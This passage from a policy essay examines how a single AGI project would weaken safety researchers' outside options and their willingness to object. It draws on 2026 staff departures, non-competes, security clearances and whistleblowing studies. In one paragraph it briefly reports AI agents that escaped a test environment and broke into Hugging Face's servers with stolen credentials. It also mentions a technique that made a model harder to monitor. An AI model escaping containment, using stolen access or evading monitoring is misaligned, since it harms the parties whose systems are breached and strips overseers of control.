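Prager and Schmitt found no sign that hospitals cut jobs after merging, as a textbook monopsonist would in order to pay less, although their estimates for employment were less precise than those for wages. They suggest that workers may instead have lost bargaining power because their alternatives had become worse. If an AGI project behaved the same way, the size of its safety team would be weak evidence of the team's independence. The project could employ as many safety researchers as the separate companies had, but each would have less bargaining power.

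An employer may gain power over its staff through a merger even if pay holds steady. Prager and Schmitt cite a study of hospital takeovers in which Janet Currie and colleagues found that nurses' wages stayed the same but they worked harder.

### Where researchers went in 2026

People who build models changed employers easily in 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the network design behind today's language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Between January and August, Barret Zoph left the startup Thinking Machines, returned briefly to OpenAI and then joined Google DeepMind, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026).

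Researchers who study how AI systems fail have made similar moves. Nicholas Carlini, an expert on attacks against AI models, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 to continue the same research. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) described Google's merger of his old group, Google Brain, into DeepMind as the most important change since he joined. A researcher who disliked the result of that merger could take his work to a competitor.

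Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after trying from inside to stop its AI deal with the Pentagon. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google's contract restricted the military's use of its AI even less than OpenAI's did. If the US government ran the only project, a researcher with the same objection would be arguing against her employer's own plans.

The most widely read resignation post was Jacob Coxon's. When he left Anthropic in early September 2026, he wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He had worked on training models, not on safety. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that two leaders of safety teams still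 at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what he said. Hubinger and Marks could probably have found work at a rival within weeks, which may have made it easier to speak, but Anthropic may also tolerate more dissent than most employers.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Engels left Google DeepMind for METR at about the same time, turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bilal Chughtai also resigned from DeepMind, according to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026). All three chose to leave, unlike the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

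These cases complicate the idea that a dissenter's protection comes from rival companies. Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes all AI companies to spend too little on safety, so the problem is not specific to one of them. A researcher who agrees gains little by moving between companies. A single project would harm her most if it weakened the organizations outside the companies. Rival companies still help her indirectly, because their offers raise her pay and show her managers that she can leave, even if she would never accept one.

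In October Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research helped make current AI possible, asked others to make the same choice. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that safety teams inside the companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He conceded that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. He suggested LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, as one place to go.

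LawZero can now hire on a larger scale. On 16 September it announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to secure computing power in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Bengio says he has a plan to raise billions more.

Some researchers think they can do more from inside a company. One METR researcher left for OpenAI, expecting it to be easier there to work out whether AI systems will soon improve themselves without much human help. Bengio's concession explains the choice, since a company's own staff see its models months before anyone else and can run experiments that outsiders can't afford.

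### Which places would remain

The table gives a judgement, not a finding from any study, of what would happen to each destination if a single project took over frontier development.

| Destination | Would it survive? | Could its staff study the most capable models? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AI company | Only as a developer of weaker systems | No |
| Independent evaluator, such as METR | Probably, if donors keep paying | Only if the project lets them in |
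| Nonprofit developer, such as LawZero | Yes, unless the law forbids its work or its funders join the project | Only models it builds itself |
| Government testing institute | Yes, though the project might absorb it | Perhaps |
| University | Yes | No, only models that anyone can download |
| Ordinary software or data firm | Yes | No, only as a customer |

Under a single project, outside evaluators would probably still exist, but they might lose access to the strongest models. 刘 (2026), in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta let METR study their strongest internal models, including the reasoning those models write out before they answer. Anthropic has also promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to that of its own staff, according to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告：AI风险太高，我们可能没时间了* (2026). Companies can withdraw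 this access, but one that did would look bad beside competitors that had not. A single project would have no competitors to be compared with, and if a government ran it, its managers could also cite secrecy as a reason to refuse access.

Without access to the project's newest system, a researcher at METR could still study published results, test older models and advise legislators, but she could not check the project's claims about that system, which was the most important part of her old job. Benton already calls the frontier "invisible to everyone outside the companies", and a single project might well publish less than those companies do.

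LawZero would stay independent of a single project only if its sponsors did. Canada and Germany, which fund it, are plausible members of an international project like the one Forethought modelled on Intelsat. If they joined one, they might move LawZero's funding into it, and researchers who had gone to Montreal to get away from the frontier companies would again be working for a frontier developer, now the only one. If the project belonged to the United States alone, the two governments would have a stronger reason to keep funding an alternative. A ban on frontier training outside the project could still limit what LawZero could build, depending on how the law defined frontier training.

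Government testing institutes present a similar problem. The UK's AI Security Institute could remain an employer separate from an American project, but the project might not show its most secret models to a foreign agency. An American institute might get access more easily, but its staff would then have the same ultimate employer as the researchers whose work they were checking.

University posts are the most secure destination, because a tenured professor can speak without much fear for her salary. But universities rely on the capable models that developers currently release for anyone to download. If a government confined frontier development to the project, those models would fall further behind each year, and the professor would know less and less about the systems she wanted to criticize.

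### How many people, and how many posts

Any employer that survives can take only as many safety researchers as it has room for. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed from the companies' staffing that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Probably the best recent count is Stephen McAleese's, posted on LessWrong in September 2025. It found about 1,100 full-time workers, some 600 in technical roles and the rest in governance and other non-technical roles. McAleese also counted organizations outside the companies, which may explain the higher figure. Both estimates predate the surge of public attention that followed Coxon's resignation.

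LawZero's new funding gives a rough idea of how many safety researchers could find work outside the AI companies. If a researcher cost C$500,000 a year, including overheads and some computing, C$300 million would pay for 120 people for five years. The cost per person is invented, and it is probably too low for anyone who needs to train large models. In a field this small, 120 posts would be a lot, but they would be far too few if several hundred company researchers wanted to leave at once.

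In the invented example, an evaluator helps the researcher much less if its posts are scarce. Suppose that a post at an evaluator with full access to the project's models would be worth 70 to her, and leaving frontier safety work altogether would be worth 30. If she could count on getting the post, her job at the project would be worth 90 after renegotiation, her job rent would be 20, and her threshold for objecting would drop from 12 to 6. If she had only a one-in-four chance of getting it, her outside option would be worth 40 on average and her threshold would be 10.5, close to the 12 she would have with no evaluator.

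A researcher's chance of getting a job outside the project would also be lowest when she most wanted one, because a reckless decision by the project would upset many of its researchers at the same time, and they would all apply to the same few organizations.

### Contracts that already limit leaving

Some researchers can't move freely even while rivals exist. A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after she leaves. Such clauses reduce how often people change jobs, according to a 2017 study by Jeffers that Prager and Schmitt cite. Whether they bind an AI researcher depends largely on where she works.

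California, home to most of the leading American AI companies, refuses to enforce almost all noncompete agreements. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since January 2024 the state has applied the rule to clauses signed elsewhere and allowed employees to sue an employer who tries to enforce one. Most Californian employees can also resign without notice. Companies can still sue under trade-secret law. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job applicants.

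The UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, gives employers more power to stop staff from joining competitors. Courts there will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than is reasonable. The law requires most employees to give only a week's notice, but contracts for senior staff often require several months. During that time, an employer can put them on "garden leave", paying them to stay away from the office and any new employer. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some UK staff. The government proposed a three-month cap on non-competes in 2023. It began consulting on further options, including a ban, in November 2025, but had not changed the law when that consultation closed in February 2026.

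A researcher who spends a year on full pay under a non-compete loses little money. But new frontier models appear every few months, and her knowledge of how to test the last one loses value in the meantime. Her general engineering skills would hold up much better, so the non-compete does most harm to the skills that only a few employers want.

A single project would hardly need non-competes to keep its staff from joining rivals, though it might use them to keep people from joining evaluators or foreign laboratories. California's Section 16600 protects a researcher's right to join a competitor, but that right would be worth little if there were no competitors. If a government banned frontier work outside the project, the ban would affect her much like a non-compete covering her whole speciality, but with no end date and no salary while she waited. Section 16600 would not help her, because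 it voids private contracts and cannot override a federal law.

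## What the employer controls after someone leaves

A government ban on frontier work elsewhere would shut a researcher out of her speciality however she left the project. Employers can treat a critic who leaves worse than other leavers. They can give a damaging reason for her departure, refuse to take her back, keep her work secret, hold her to a promise of silence and, under some contracts, cancel pay she has already earned. A government employer can also revoke her security clearance.

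One more term adds this to the bargaining model. Let *h* be the amount by which leaving on bad terms lowers her outside option, compared with leaving on good terms. If dismissal for objecting would mean leaving on bad terms, she objects only if

*s* × *b* > *q* × (*V*<sub>in</sub> − *V*<sub>out</sub> + *h*).

In the invented example with one employer and renegotiated pay, her job rent was 40 and her threshold 12. If an angry dismissal would also reduce the value of her outside option from 30 to 10, a loss *h* of 20, the threshold rises to 18. Rival companies may discount what a competitor says about her, so with rivals *h* might be only 5, and the threshold would rise from 3 to 4.5.

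Once she has left, she has no job to lose, so only *h* can deter her from speaking in public. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the project would respond to a critical interview by doing her that harm of 20. The interview then has to be worth more than 10 to her, which is nearly the threshold she faced as an employee. Former staff are among the few people who understand a project's decisions and can describe them without losing their jobs, but an employer with a strong hold over them can keep them quiet too.

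### References and the stated reason

Many large American companies confirm only a former employee's job title and dates of employment because they fear defamation suits. The reason for a dismissal still gets out through press statements and mutual acquaintances, and employers draw conclusions from the mere fact that someone lost her job. *Layoffs and Lemons* (Gibbons and Katz, 1991) compared workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed with workers whom an employer had chosen to lay off. Among white-collar workers, those chosen for layoff took longer to find work and earned less when they did, which fits the idea that new employers suspected they had been let go for a reason.

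Another AI company can look past that suspicion. Its staff have probably read the researcher's papers and worked with some of her former colleagues, and it can test her skills on its own models. A bank can do little of this, so it has to rely more on what her last employer says. If only one project existed, the bank would be a typical next employer. Independent evaluators would know her work better, but those that relied on the project for access might hesitate to hire someone its managers had accused of carelessness with secrets, even if nobody at the project asked them to turn her away.

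### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing hub. OpenAI brought in METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, helped lead the company's work on safety cases. OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October.

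When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust its work depends on. On 9 October it added that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face break-in.

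Some details came out two weeks later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals. It has not publicly described the information or conduct at issue.

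Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that the company was inventing its rules as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they then stood. Korbak said separately that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

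Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning closely enough to catch dangerous plans. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. In his own post, he said OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

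Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which OpenAI had let her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one. According to the letter, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

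Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about a technique that made OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They say the article hurt their efforts to limit such techniques across the industry. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI never raised it with them. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors within the company, and to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

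Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The company may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. The disappearing messages count somewhat against the researchers, because nobody can now read those chats to check what they shared. But OpenAI's managers wrote the rules, ran the investigation and chose how much of it to disclose. The three researchers could answer a charge of mishandling information only in general terms, since showing the documents would probably break the same rules.

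The charge would also hurt their prospects for nearly any safety job. Evaluators and government institutes need staff whom developers will trust with secrets, so an accusation of carelessness with secrets is about the most damaging one a safety researcher could face, even if it is unfair.

The letter says that colleagues who remain at OpenAI are now afraid to speak because nobody knows what is allowed. Its writers are not neutral, and they don't say how many colleagues are afraid. The mechanism is still plausible, because staff who cannot tell which conduct gets people dismissed have to assume a higher *q*, even for conversations the company would have allowed.

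### What rivals offer someone who has been dismissed

Neither ABC News, a week after the dismissals, nor EconoTimes, three weeks after, named a new employer for any of the three. Their earlier careers suggest some places that might take them. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and other misaligned behaviour. Under a single project, Anthropic would no longer be one of those options.

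Barret Zoph's return to OpenAI in January 2026 shows that a former employer's accusation may not stop a competitor from hiring someone. Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph, its chief technology officer. Its chief executive, Mira Murati, told staff that the reason was "unethical conduct", according to a report cited by Fortune (2026). Gizmodo reported that people close to the company alleged he had shared confidential information with competitors. About an hour after Murati confirmed his departure, OpenAI announced that it had hired him. An OpenAI executive said that the hire had been in the works for weeks and that Zoph had told Murati, two days before she dismissed him, that he might leave. Zoph and the two companies did not comment on the record to Fortune.

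The accusation resembled the one OpenAI later made against its safety researchers, but Zoph was unemployed for perhaps an hour afterward. He was a sought-after builder of models, so his case shows the best outcome that a market with rival employers can offer.

Safety researchers who left voluntarily in 2024 also did well. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, as did OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, started his own company. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune (2024).

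Baseball again shows how employers acting together can shut out people who leave. In 1946, several players left the American major leagues for better pay in Mexico, and the baseball commissioner barred them from returning for five years. He lifted the ban in 1949 while facing lawsuits over it. A single AGI project could produce the same effect without announcing a ban, by telling any former critic who applied that it had no vacancy. The prospect would matter most to researchers who leave in protest but hope to return under better managers.

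### Can a dismissal help someone's career?

Publicity can help a dismissed researcher. Petryszyn (2026), in *Zwolniony z OpenAI Polak ostrzega*, reported Korbak's warning that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The article ran on a Polish site best known for video games, whose readers had probably never heard of Korbak. Journalists and legislators may now be willing to talk to him, and a funder who distrusts OpenAI may even count the dismissal in his favour.

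Leopold Aschenbrenner is the best example of someone whose career took off after a dismissal. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a document about preparing for AGI with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive, and that the company was also punishing him for a memo to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. thezvi notes in *OpenAI #8* that the detailed account of these events is Aschenbrenner's own. Within two months of his dismissal, he had published the essay series that made him famous, and he then set up an investment fund that grew to more than a billion dollars.

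Both men could use their fame because other people wanted what they had to offer. Aschenbrenner's investors were betting on an industry of competing companies, which he knew from inside. If a single project built AGI, a dismissed safety researcher could still write a widely read essay about it and might live well on book sales and lectures, but fame would not give her another frontier model to test. Publicity also does little for junior staff, whom reporters don't know, and nothing for someone whose dismissal stays secret, as it might if a state-run project classified the circumstances.

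### Work that nobody outside can see

Researchers normally prove their ability by publishing, but much safety work inside AI companies is never published. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied AGI governance at OpenAI until April 2024, described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI risks at the company (Fortune, 2024). He said its communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what was fit to publish. Even if an employer holds back a researcher's papers only to avoid bad publicity, she has less to show the next employer.

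Companies that compete for researchers have a reason to let them publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who had received several job offers at once. Firms that let their scientists publish offered each person roughly a quarter less than firms that did not, so firms could evidently offer the freedom to publish in place of some pay. A single project would have no competing offers to match. Its managers could forbid publication, or allow it only for people they trusted, which would give the best outside options to the researchers least likely to need them.

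Confidentiality agreements extend this control from papers to conversation. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, as the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). About half of the signers stayed anonymous, including two who had already left OpenAI and so must have been worried about something other than losing a job there.

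American law makes some exceptions to such agreements. Since 2016, a federal statute has protected people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but a reckless training run may break no law. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further. It forbids large AI developers to stop safety staff from telling the authorities about a substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Neither statute protects a researcher who tells newspapers what she knows, and a federal project could probably ignore the California one.

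### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

Technology companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest (become the employee's property) over several years. A researcher who is dismissed loses any shares that have not vested. In 2024, people leaving OpenAI learned that they might lose even their vested shares.

The company asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement that barred them from ever criticizing it or disclosing that the ban existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, as the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that May. Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that he estimated made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

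OpenAI retreated within a week. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with similar provisions, some of which bore his signature. OpenAI shares could not be sold on an open market, so staff relied on occasional sales to turn them into cash, and the documents also let the company exclude former staff from those sales. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. In June it said that former and current staff could take part in share sales on equal terms.

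No court ruled on whether the clause was lawful, and OpenAI apparently never used it. But as long as people believed OpenAI might, they had a reason to keep quiet, so in the model even an unused threat raises *h*. Staff already had a duty to keep the company's secrets, and the new promise went well beyond that by covering opinions and public facts.

Press coverage and anger among staff probably forced the change, and competition for talent may have helped. A single private project would face the same reporters but would have less reason to worry about losing recruits. A government project would pay salaries and pensions instead of shares, which would give people who leave more security. Retired federal officials forfeit their pensions only if they are convicted of certain serious offences, but these include disclosing classified information.

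### When the state decides who may work

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. In the United States, an employer or agency has to sponsor the application, so people cannot apply on their own. If a state-run project classified frontier AI, a researcher would need a clearance to work there, and probably also to check the project's systems for an outside evaluator. A researcher who lost the clearance would then probably be unable to do either job.

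The most famous loss of a security clearance was that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. In 1949 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the bomb anyway. In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Most of its charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, whom officials had known about for years, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

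A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The government's lawyer could use classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not read because they had no clearances. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet, but voted two to one to recommend against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Commission agreed by four votes to one. In its main opinion, it cited defects of character and his associations, and said it had not relied on his views about the bomb.

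The Commission decided only that Oppenheimer should have no further access to its secrets. It did not convict him of anything, and its main opinion did not call him disloyal, although one commissioner did so separately. Scientists watching the case could reasonably suspect that the Commission had withdrawn his clearance because it disliked his advice, but it did not decide that the government may do that. Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire the day after the ruling, so the Commission could have ended his access by letting the contract lapse.

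J. Robert Oppenheimer kept his livelihood after the government revoked his security clearance in 1954, because he directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a private institution whose trustees reappointed him that autumn. He never regained his influence over nuclear policy, though the government gave him a major award in 1963. The Department of Energy annulled the revocation in 2022, 55 years after his death, on the grounds that the process had been flawed.

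William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and general manager of a Maryland company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his clearance over alleged associations with Communists, including his former wife, and the company had to let him go. He had earned $18,000 a year. He could find no work in aeronautics and became a draftsman at an architectural firm for about $4,400, about a quarter of his old pay. This was a steeper fall than the invented researcher's drop from 100 to 30.

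At Greene's hearings, the government relied on statements from informants whose names he did not know and whom he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled for him in Greene v. McElroy (1959). Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion held that neither Congress nor the president had authorized the Defense Department to take away a person's job through a procedure that did not let him confront and cross-examine his accusers. The Court therefore did not decide whether the Constitution would forbid such a procedure if Congress or the president approved it. It also did not say that anyone has a right to a clearance.

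In 1960 President Eisenhower issued an order that gave contractors' staff hearings with a limited right to cross-examine. In 1964, eleven years after Greene lost his job, the Supreme Court ruled that he could claim his lost earnings. An AI researcher's knowledge of current models would be out of date long before a case like his ended. Later law has been less favorable to employees. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Court held that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance.

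Clearances are meant to prevent leaks like that of Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. If a project's model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be irresponsible to let just anyone read its test results. Someone could also steal the model's weights and remove its safeguards, so a good safety researcher might want strict vetting even if it put her own career at risk.

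That argument justifies having clearances, but it doesn't justify letting the managers a researcher criticizes decide whether she keeps hers. Oppenheimer's case had that defect, because Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Commission, had opposed him over the hydrogen bomb. Greene's case suggests that a fairer process would need charges specific enough to answer and a chance to question the people who made them. Speed and pay while the case was pending would also matter.

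### Secrecy after the job ends

Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst, left the agency after the fall of Saigon and wrote *Decent Interval* (1977), which accused American officials of bungling the evacuation and abandoning Vietnamese who had helped them. When he joined the CIA, he had promised to publish nothing about it without the agency's approval, but he did not submit the manuscript. The government sued, though it accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

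In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court ruled six to three, without hearing oral argument, that Snepp had violated a position of trust. He had to hand over all his profits from the book, and a court order required him to submit his future writing about the agency for review. The decision upheld the duty to submit a manuscript, but it did not hold that the CIA may suppress unclassified material. The Court noted that if he and the agency had disagreed after a review, the agency would have had to go to court to stop publication. The Court did not consider whether a writer might have a defence if the book revealed serious wrongdoing.

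A former project researcher who had promised to submit her writing for review could publish criticism that revealed no secrets, but only after the project's reviewers had read it. They could not lawfully block an opinion just because they disliked it, but they could take months and dispute individual sentences. If she objected to a training run planned for next month, a six-month delay would be as bad as a ban. Five former officials challenged the US government's prepublication review system partly over such delays, and a federal appeals court rejected their claims in 2021.

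Prepublication review also benefits the researcher. Clearance protects her from prosecution for what the manuscript contains, and she learns from the review what she may disclose. The three OpenAI researchers complained that nobody had told them this. A project could make the arrangement fair by giving reviewers a short deadline and allowing publication if they miss it.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

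The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British group working on the atomic bomb. He had joined because he feared Germany would build one first. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave. He is usually counted as the only scientist who quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds before the bomb was ready.

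In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalls that James Chadwick, who led the British group, told him American intelligence had a thick file on him. According to the file, he planned to return to Britain, join the air force and parachute into Soviet-held territory to give away the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that some of it was fabricated, and he got permission to leave. Chadwick asked him not to tell colleagues his real reason, so they agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. It later turned out that she had not survived. He sailed for Britain at Christmas 1944. A box holding his research notes and letters disappeared on the journey, and he never saw it again.

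The authorities had a good reason to stop Rotblat from describing the bomb to the public, but secrecy didn't justify hiding his motive for leaving from scientists at Los Alamos who already knew how the bomb worked. Hiding it protected the project's morale and kept his colleagues from weighing his reasons against their own. In Hirschman's terms, Rotblat used exit but lost the chance to combine it with voice.

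Rotblat's exit had no visible effect on the bomb. The project tested one in July 1945, and he heard about Hiroshima on the radio. He had returned to the University of Liverpool, where he ran research in nuclear physics, and he later became a professor at a London medical school and worked on the medical uses of radiation. He could leave the only Western bomb project without leaving his field because universities and hospitals also wanted nuclear physicists. A specialist in testing secret AI models could not leave the only organization building AGI and stay in the same field.

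Rotblat's influence came years later and from outside. After American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, he worked out from fallout measurements that most of its energy and radioactivity came from fission, and he published this while officials were still playing down the danger. He also helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with him. All this depended on his independent post and on the bomb being public knowledge by then. A warning about an AI system that comes ten years after its release might be useless.

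In the same essay he tried to explain why others had stayed. He thought most were not troubled by moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Of those who did have doubts, many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and some wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over. He wrote that a few stayed because they feared leaving would damage their careers.

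## Evidence that outside options affect speaking up

Rotblat judged his colleagues' motives from memory, forty years later. Economists have since measured more directly how the prospect of losing a job affects what people report. Their subjects did not build AI, and most could have found similar work elsewhere, so applying the findings to a single AGI project is an inference. But several of the studies isolate the relevant factor, how much a person would lose if her employer dismissed her.

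Silence is hard to measure because it leaves no record. A regulator may receive fewer complaints because workplaces have improved or because workers have become more afraid. Sexual harassment illustrates how much can go unreported. Dahl and Knepper calculate that at least 1 in 28 American workers say in anonymous surveys that they experience it each year, but only about 1 in 11,000 files a formal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination.

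Changes in unemployment insurance offer a way around the problem. When a state raises its benefits, workers who could claim them lose less income if they are dismissed, but nothing changes inside their workplaces. If fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, they should report more when benefits rise and less when they fall.

### Safety complaints

American workers can report a dangerous workplace to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces safety rules. Their complaints started 19 percent of its inspections between 2006 and 2016, according to Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-driven regulation*. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, found that workers filed more safety complaints after large increases in unemployment benefits, and that violations and penalties rose as well.

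The rise in violations makes the result more convincing, because inspectors would have found little if higher benefits had only made workers more willing to get back at a disliked boss. Workers seem to have known about real hazards and kept quiet about them while being fired meant a larger loss of income.

The effect came mainly from firms with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. The condition for objecting predicts this, because a better outside option lowers a worker's threshold for objecting in proportion to *q*, the chance that the firm dismisses her. Suppose higher benefits make her outside option worth 10 more and her pay stays the same. Her threshold then falls by 3 in a firm that dismisses three in ten objectors, and by 0.1 in a firm that dismisses one in a hundred.

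The extra complaints came mainly from badly run firms, which would be hard to explain if states had chosen to raise unemployment benefits when workers were becoming bolder anyway. A more serious limitation for the AGI case is that benefits replace only part of a wage for some months and do nothing about a bad reference or a lost career.

Dahl and Knepper cite a finding that serious injuries fell by 12 percent in states that adopted whistleblower protections in the 1970s and 1980s. They also cite a finding that when a federal programme called Secure Communities stepped up immigration enforcement, Hispanic workers complained less about poor conditions and their injury rates rose. Workers who fear deportation have far more to lose than a wage, and some AI researchers face a milder version of this threat because their right to stay in the country depends on their employer.

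Workers also respond to signs that a complaint will achieve something. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025, preliminary draft) compares counties where OSHA had issued a press release about a violator with counties in the same state where the penalty was too small for one. After a press release, tips about nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15 percent, and the effect wore off after roughly six months. The increase came mainly from states with high union membership. This may mean that a better chance of success (*s* in the model) leads people to speak up only where somebody can protect them from retaliation.

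### Harassment complaints when alternatives got worse

Dahl and Knepper looked for underreporting by tracking the share of EEOC charges that had merit, meaning that the employer settled, the worker withdrew the charge after receiving some benefit, or the agency found reasonable cause to believe her. If workers with worse alternatives put up with more before complaining, as the model predicts, milder cases go unreported, the remaining complaints are more serious on average, and a larger share should have merit.

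Dahl and Knepper published the final version of the study in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026. It covers about 195,000 sexual harassment charges filed between 1995 and 2016, of which about a quarter had merit. Each additional percentage point of county unemployment raised that share by 0.07 percentage points. The effect is in the predicted direction but tiny. The rise in unemployment during the Great Recession, from 4.5 to 10 percent, would have added only about 0.4 points.

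A cut in North Carolina's unemployment benefits had a much larger effect. In July 2013 the state lowered the maximum weekly payment from $535 to $350 and shortened how long people could claim it, which halved the maximum total from about $14,000 to $7,000. Stricter rules also excluded many claimants. Over the next two years or so, the share of recently unemployed people who received benefits fell from 33 percent to 10 percent. The share of harassment charges with merit rose by 6.7 percentage points relative to other Southern states, from a starting level of 21.1 percent. Dahl and Knepper give these figures in the appendix to the final article.

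The 2022 version of the study turns this into an estimate of missing complaints. After the cut, workers in North Carolina filed 778 charges, of which 192, or 24.7 percent, had merit. Dahl and Knepper put the effect of the cut at 7 points in that version, so without it the share would have been 17.7 percent. If *x* is the number of additional charges, all without merit, that would bring the share down to that level, then

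192 / (778 + *x*) = 0.177,

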